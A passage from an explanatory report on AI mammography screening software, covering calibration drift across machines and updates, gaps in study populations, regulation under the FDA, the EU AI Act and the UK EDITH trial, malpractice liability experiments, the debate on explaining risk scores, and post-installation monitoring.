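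In the Swedish study by Schurz and colleagues, all three systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips machines do not always make the scores less accurate. Cut-offs set on Philips images led the systems to find 13 to 33% fewer cancers on GE images, while cut-offs set on GE images raised false alarms on Philips images by 63 to 442%. Cut-offs set only on women in their forties more than doubled false alarms in the general population. A clinic therefore cannot tell from another clinic's experience whether its own scores will be too high or too low.

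An update to the same machine can have a similar effect. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe such an upgrade that changed image sharpness in a way people could hardly see. Their audit covered 498 British machines of seven models, with between two and seven software versions in use for each model. Some sites also had their own image-processing settings.

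The same problem arose when Kelly and colleagues connected Google's model to two London screening services without letting it affect decisions. They had set its cut-offs on images from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. Raising the cut-offs reduced these rates to 6.7% and 10%. A rise in recalls is easy to see. If an update had lowered the scores instead, the first sign might have been a fall in flags that was easy to overlook, and the missed cancers would have appeared years later. Two months of data from both services were also too little to compare groups of women.

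Differences in accuracy caused by mammography machines can be mistaken for differences between groups of women. If a city's poorer districts have older machines, a model could be less accurate for their residents because of the equipment, and auditors who compared results only by ethnicity or income would attribute the gap to the wrong cause.

### Women the studies leave out

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in screen reading, did not record race or ethnicity, so its favourable results cannot be broken down by either. The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used machines from five manufacturers and recorded age and breast density.

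Audits leave out some women. Both ASSURE and the Google study excluded women with breast implants. Kelly and colleagues also excluded healthy women who had no later screen to confirm that they were free of cancer, and acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances keep them from regular screening. The ethnicity records at NHS sites were inconsistent or incomplete. A weakness in the scores may therefore be most likely to go unnoticed for the women about whom least is known.

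### Whether readers adjust

No study has tested whether clinicians rely less on a score when the woman belongs to a group for which the model is less accurate. The reading experiments varied the advice, the explanations and the order of reading, but not what readers knew about the model's accuracy in different groups.

Readers rarely have the figures they need, because a product shows a score or a mark without the error rates for women of the patient's age or breast density. Most of the Swedish radiologists surveyed wanted information about training data, but that is also often incomplete. Blum and colleagues learned from an iCAD executive that the company had trained ProFound AI mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images, but they found no detailed published account. Nguyen warns in RSNA's report on his study that software a hospital buys may not perform equally well for all its patients.

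Even good subgroup figures would be easy to misuse. If a model raises more false alarms in a group, a clinician may want to discount its flags, and if it misses more cancers there, she should discount its low scores. She could not tell which to do from a general warning that the model is "less accurate" for Black women or older women. She would need to know how many of the flagged and unflagged women in that group have cancer when the model is used with her clinic's cut-off and machines.

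Adjusting for a feature visible in the image would be simpler. The Emory model missed 34% of the cancers in examinations with calcifications, compared with 15% in those with masses. A reader who sees suspicious calcifications could reasonably give a low score little weight, regardless of the woman's demographic group. An experiment could give such figures to one group of readers but not another, then count how many of the cancers missed by the model each group finds.

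## Rules, liability and the case for requiring reasons

Most of the rules on mammography software apply to the company that makes it. The clinician who signs the report has few specific duties under them but is usually still responsible for the result.

### The American order on risk scores

In the United States, the FDA regulates products such as Clairity's five-year risk score, but not the practice of medicine. Under the agency's May 2025 order for the score, a doctor may consider it only after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram. The software accepts only certain images from two Hologic systems. The label must warn clinicians to take other clinical information into account and not to let the score guide their reading of the images. The order does not require clinicians to record how they weighed the score or why they disregarded it.

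The company's duties are much more detailed. It had to test the software on a representative group of patients whose data it had not used in training. It had to report ranking and calibration by site, demographic group and imaging system, and show that the score is reproducible across different equipment and patient positions. The label must give these results and name any groups for whom the software may work less well or has not been validated.

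The risks listed by the FDA include over-reliance and patients assuming that a low score means negligible risk. The agency addresses both with labelling and monitoring after release. A printed warning probably offers little protection, since videos about the failures of medical AI made no significant difference to radiologists' errors in the online reading experiment.

The order does not entitle doctors or patients to an explanation of an individual score. The company must give the FDA a technical description of the model, including its inputs and outputs, but the case for the product depends on its tested accuracy.

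After release, the company must monitor performance, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well the software currently works. Pooling data from many clinics will help, but the company still has to wait years for the outcomes. Until then, its summaries of current performance can include only the cancers that appear early.

### European duties that start in 2028

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on "deployers", the hospitals and clinics that use the software. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, which is generally the case for mammography software. The manufacturer can then cover both laws in one assessment. The table sets out the main provisions.

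| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Mammography software in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital or clinic | Competent overseers, monitoring, and suspension of use if a risk appears | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital or clinic | An explanation for people whom certain decisions affect | Not covered |
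| Medical Device Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | Assessment before sale and surveillance afterwards | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever controls the data | Information about the logic of fully automated decisions | In force, but of little use while a radiologist decides |

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. A manufacturer could plausibly meet this requirement by providing clear error rates and instructions, without explaining why one mammogram scored 8 and another 3.

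Article 26 requires that the people who oversee the system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support may be the hardest to provide, because checking takes up the time the software is meant to save, as the managers who introduced the Danish knee X-ray software recognised.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list includes the triage of emergency patients but not the reading of screening mammograms, and systems that read them count as high-risk only through medical device law. *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024), a study of French law and clinicians' views, associates the high-risk category for medical devices with a "right to explanation",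 but the wording of Article 86 is narrower.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable, National Law Review reports. They will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines.

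Until then, European clinicians work mainly under device law, data protection law and national rules. Desmoulin notes that the Medical Device Regulation contains relatively little about how a device processes data. The GDPR goes further by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved", but this duty concerns decisions that are fully automated or in which the human part is negligible. A programme in which a radiologist reads every image would normally fall outside that category, while one that left low-scoring mammograms unread, as in one arm of the Spanish trial, would come much closer to it.

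Since 2021, France's Public Health Code has required health professionals to inform patients about the use of such systems. It also requires designers to make the systems' operation explainable to users. Desmoulin points out that lawyers still have to settle what an explanation must contain and what happens if a technical explanation is impossible.

### The British position

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises the British governments on screening. Its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) told services to use AI only in research, with approval from their regional commissioners and the relevant research committee. *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021) reports that the UK NSC's review then found the evidence "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for classifying mammograms. The UK NSC (2023) later announced that it was sponsoring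 a prospective study, partly to find out how staff would interact with the software.

That study is EDITH, a randomised trial that began recruiting in November 2026. The NHS will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms, with all the women at a given clinic on a given day in the same arm:

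- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and the software then looks for cancers that the reader missed.
- The software reads first. One person reads the mammograms it rates as low-risk, and two read the rest.

Disagreements about recall go to arbitration by a third expert or a panel. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration, so no reader can dismiss the software's strongest warnings alone. In Germany, if a radiologist rejects an alert, there may be no further review. According to the registration, at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. But if one reader and the software both classify a mammogram as normal, nobody else reviews it under the procedure as described.

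In the EDITH trial, an AI arm will be acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. The Spanish procedure, which added seven, would have failed, while MASAI's increase of about 1.5 would be within the limit, although that comparison doesn't allow for chance. Researchers will also record how long readers spend on the task, how many mammograms they read in a batch and which software they use. The main analysis will be done before the interval cancers are known. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so three years of follow-up for the last women recruited would run to late 2031.

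Women can opt out, and two experts will then read the mammogram without AI, according to the participant information from the University of Warwick (2026). If a woman opts out only after her appointment, the software may already have read her images, and the programme cannot undo that.

The government wants the trial to show whether one specialist can safely do the work of two. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

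### What mock jurors decided

When a radiologist dismisses a flag and the woman is later diagnosed with cancer, the software's output is a dated record that something on the image looked suspicious. That record could make it easier to blame the radiologist, even though most flags in screening are false alarms.

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a patient must show harm, fault and a causal link between them to succeed in a claim based on fault. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the legal literature, argues that opacity makes it harder to establish causation and to divide responsibility between doctor and developer. This is a serious difficulty when the software missed the cancer, but if the software correctly flagged it, the patient's lawyer can point to that flag without knowing how the model produced it.

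An older review of British and Irish law, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. It also cites British data showing that most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis, a claim that could also arise when a radiologist dismisses an AI system's flag.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that tested how the public would judge such cases. More than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, which led to delayed treatment and the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied what participants learned about the software's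 result and its error rates.

Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the software had flagged the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026). They were more lenient when they learned the software's error rates. For a flagged image, the relevant rate is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. For an unflagged image, it is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged images that show disease.

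These rates could help a breast radiologist a great deal. In the Emory audit, 7 to 8% of the women Lunit's software flagged had cancer, a false discovery rate of 92 to 93%. A juror who knows only that "the AI found it" may assume that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning, but may see why she dismissed it if told that more than nine in ten such warnings are false.

A second experiment, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a CT scan on which the software had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist saw none. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably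 between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

The patient suffered the same injury and the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. A second reading may help real patients if radiologists look carefully, but a department could also adopt a cursory one mainly for legal protection. The design favours procedures like ScreenTrustCAD's, in which radiologists form an opinion before they see the software's, over MASAI's, in which they see the score first.

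Neither experiment used a mammogram, and the second did not test a case in which the software missed the abnormality. Participants read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The results are better evidence of which facts influence people's judgments than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

### The incentive to recall

Even an uncertain threat of liability can change what a radiologist does. Suppose p is the chance that a flagged woman has cancer, L is the expected cost to the radiologist of missing it, and c is the cost to her of one more recall. If she considered only her own interests, she would recall the woman when:

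p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose her threshold is 4%, and having the flag on record raises L by 40%, roughly the relative difference between the two groups of jurors. Her threshold then falls to 4% / 1.4, or 2.9%. Of the flags that the London readers overruled, 3.9% were on women with cancer. A radiologist who could not tell which of these women were more likely to have cancer would dismiss all the flags at a threshold of 4% and recall all the women at 2.9%. Recalling them all would have more than doubled the recall rate in London.

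The numbers are only an illustration, but the imbalance is real. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, while the woman bears most of the burden of a false alarm. Audits of recall rates discourage unnecessary recalls, since a radiologist who recalls everyone will have to justify it.

Agreeing with the software may also protect a doctor from liability when the software is wrong. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports on an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment. Doctors who accepted advice to use a nonstandard treatment were probably safer from liability than many would expect. Treatment advice differs from a mark on a mammogram, but if the same holds in screening, radiologists have a legal reason to agree with the software whether or not it flags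 an image, which would make them a poor check on its mistakes.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC that software companies would have "a stronger hand" and would probably be better able to protect themselves from liability. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* found that Swedish breast radiologists were uncertain about liability and saw the radiologist's responsibility as somewhat greater with AI than without it.

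### Whether clinicians need reasons

The law generally holds clinicians responsible for their decisions without guaranteeing them an explanation of the risk scores they use. Some philosophers think clinicians need such an explanation to do their job well, while others think evidence that the scores are accurate is enough.

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) make the case for reasons from the clinician's point of view. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and discovers a genetic link to a disease she had overlooked. She changes her mind because of what she has learned. With an opaque model, she could have reached the same decision only by deferring to it, and would have learned nothing she could use with her next patient.

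Reasons can also help doctors recognize when to reject advice. A doctor who knew that a biopsy clip had raised a woman's Mirai score could avoid counting the biopsy twice. Knowing only that the model is accurate on average would not help the doctor identify which patients need that correction.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring reasons, because doctors often rely on treatments whose workings they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and the evidence that it worked justified its use.

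Plausible reasoning can also lead to harmful treatment. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can be fatal. A large trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs increased deaths. An explanation that satisfies a radiologist could likewise give her confidence in a wrong score. On this view, a hospital should prefer an accurate opaque model to a less accurate one that it can explain.

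Lim and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that researchers can test whether a model is accurate and fair without knowing how it works, and they do not claim that transparency is always necessary or worthwhile. They also accept a separate explanation of an opaque model only if it closely matches how the model reached its result. For the most accurate models, such an explanation may be impossible, or too complicated for anyone to understand. Most heatmaps would probably not meet this standard, and the reading experiments give only mixed evidence that heatmaps improve decisions.

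The comparison with drugs has limits too. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but a software update or a new mammography machine can shift a model's scores. Unlike a doctor prescribing aspirin, a radiologist who oversees a model also has to decide when it is wrong about a particular woman, and a trial that measures average results gives little help with that decision.

A defender of tested accuracy could reply that the clinician should then overrule the prediction less often. Radiologists in the online experiment were usually wrong when they departed from a suggestion. If clinicians introduce more errors than they correct by overruling predictions, a fixed rule tested in a trial, as in ScreenTrustMRI, is the better policy. Reasons are valuable for decisions only if they help clinicians correct more errors or introduce fewer.

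But a fixed rule prevents clinicians from using information that the model lacks. The Copenhagen radiologists who found cancers among women with low scores could see earlier mammograms that were not available to the software. They could contribute without knowing how the software calculated its scores, but it would have helped them to know what information it lacked.

Clinicians seem to care more about a model's training data and validation than about its internal logic. Desmoulin found a strong preference of this kind in 15 interviews with cancer professionals and AI specialists and in questionnaires from seven neurologists. All the participants were involved in developing medical AI, so they may have been unusually comfortable with it. Desmoulin also acknowledges that some clinicians may not see new risks, in which case their lack of interest in a model's logic would be a poor guide to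 what the law should require.

The case for requiring a reason for each prediction is strongest for future-risk scores, because they give the doctor nothing to inspect and take years to test. But faithful explanations of these scores are also the hardest to turn into something a doctor can check.

Some ethicists hold that patients are owed an explanation of decisions about their bodies, whether or not it improves the outcome. Evidence of accuracy, such as counts of cancers found or missed, cannot settle this objection, and Lim and colleagues set it aside.

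### Who watches the software after installation

If accuracy is to replace reasons, somebody has to keep measuring it after a hospital installs the software. Some problems appear within weeks and others only after years. The table gives an example for a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, using Norwegian rates of recall and interval cancer and the German rate of second-look alerts. The warning limits are three standard deviations from the expected number, and chance alone rarely produces a difference that large.

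| Measure | Expected number | Warning limit | When the clinic knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 34 a month | Above 51 | The following month |
| Alerts accepted | 41 of 86 a year | Below 27 or above 55 | The end of the year |
| Interval cancers | 20 from a year's screening | Above 33 | Two years after the last of those screens |

A sudden rise in recalls like the one Google's model would have caused in London would be obvious within a month. But a 50% rise in interval cancers, from 20 to about 30, would still be within the limit, so the clinic would need to combine its data with other clinics' data to detect it. Detecting a problem in a small group of women would take even longer.

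The acceptance rate is quick to calculate but hard to interpret. A fall could mean that radiologists have stopped paying attention, or that an update has made the alerts worse. To tell which, the hospital has to keep the score, the radiologist's opinion before she saw it and her final decision, then link them to later diagnoses. Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the software's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months would delete most of them before the interval cancers appeared.

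Responsibility for this work is divided. In the United States, the FDA's order requires Clairity to monitor its own product, while each mammography facility audits its physicians' recalls and detected cancers. Neither duty produces a count of the cancers missed after a doctor followed or overruled a score. The order also does not set a level of accuracy below which sales must stop, although the FDA has general powers over unsafe devices. In England, one of EDITH's aims is to develop a surveillance method for a national roll-out.

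A clinic can switch the software off, but it may have to find more readers the same day. From August 2028, European hospitals will have to suspend a system and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Hospital managers may be slow to reach that conclusion if they have reorganised work around the time the software saves. An outside body with access to the data, such as a national screening programme, would have less to lose by stopping the software and could compare many clinics. It would also need a threshold for stopping it, agreed in advance, because the first few missed cancers at any single hospital will be hard to tell from chance.
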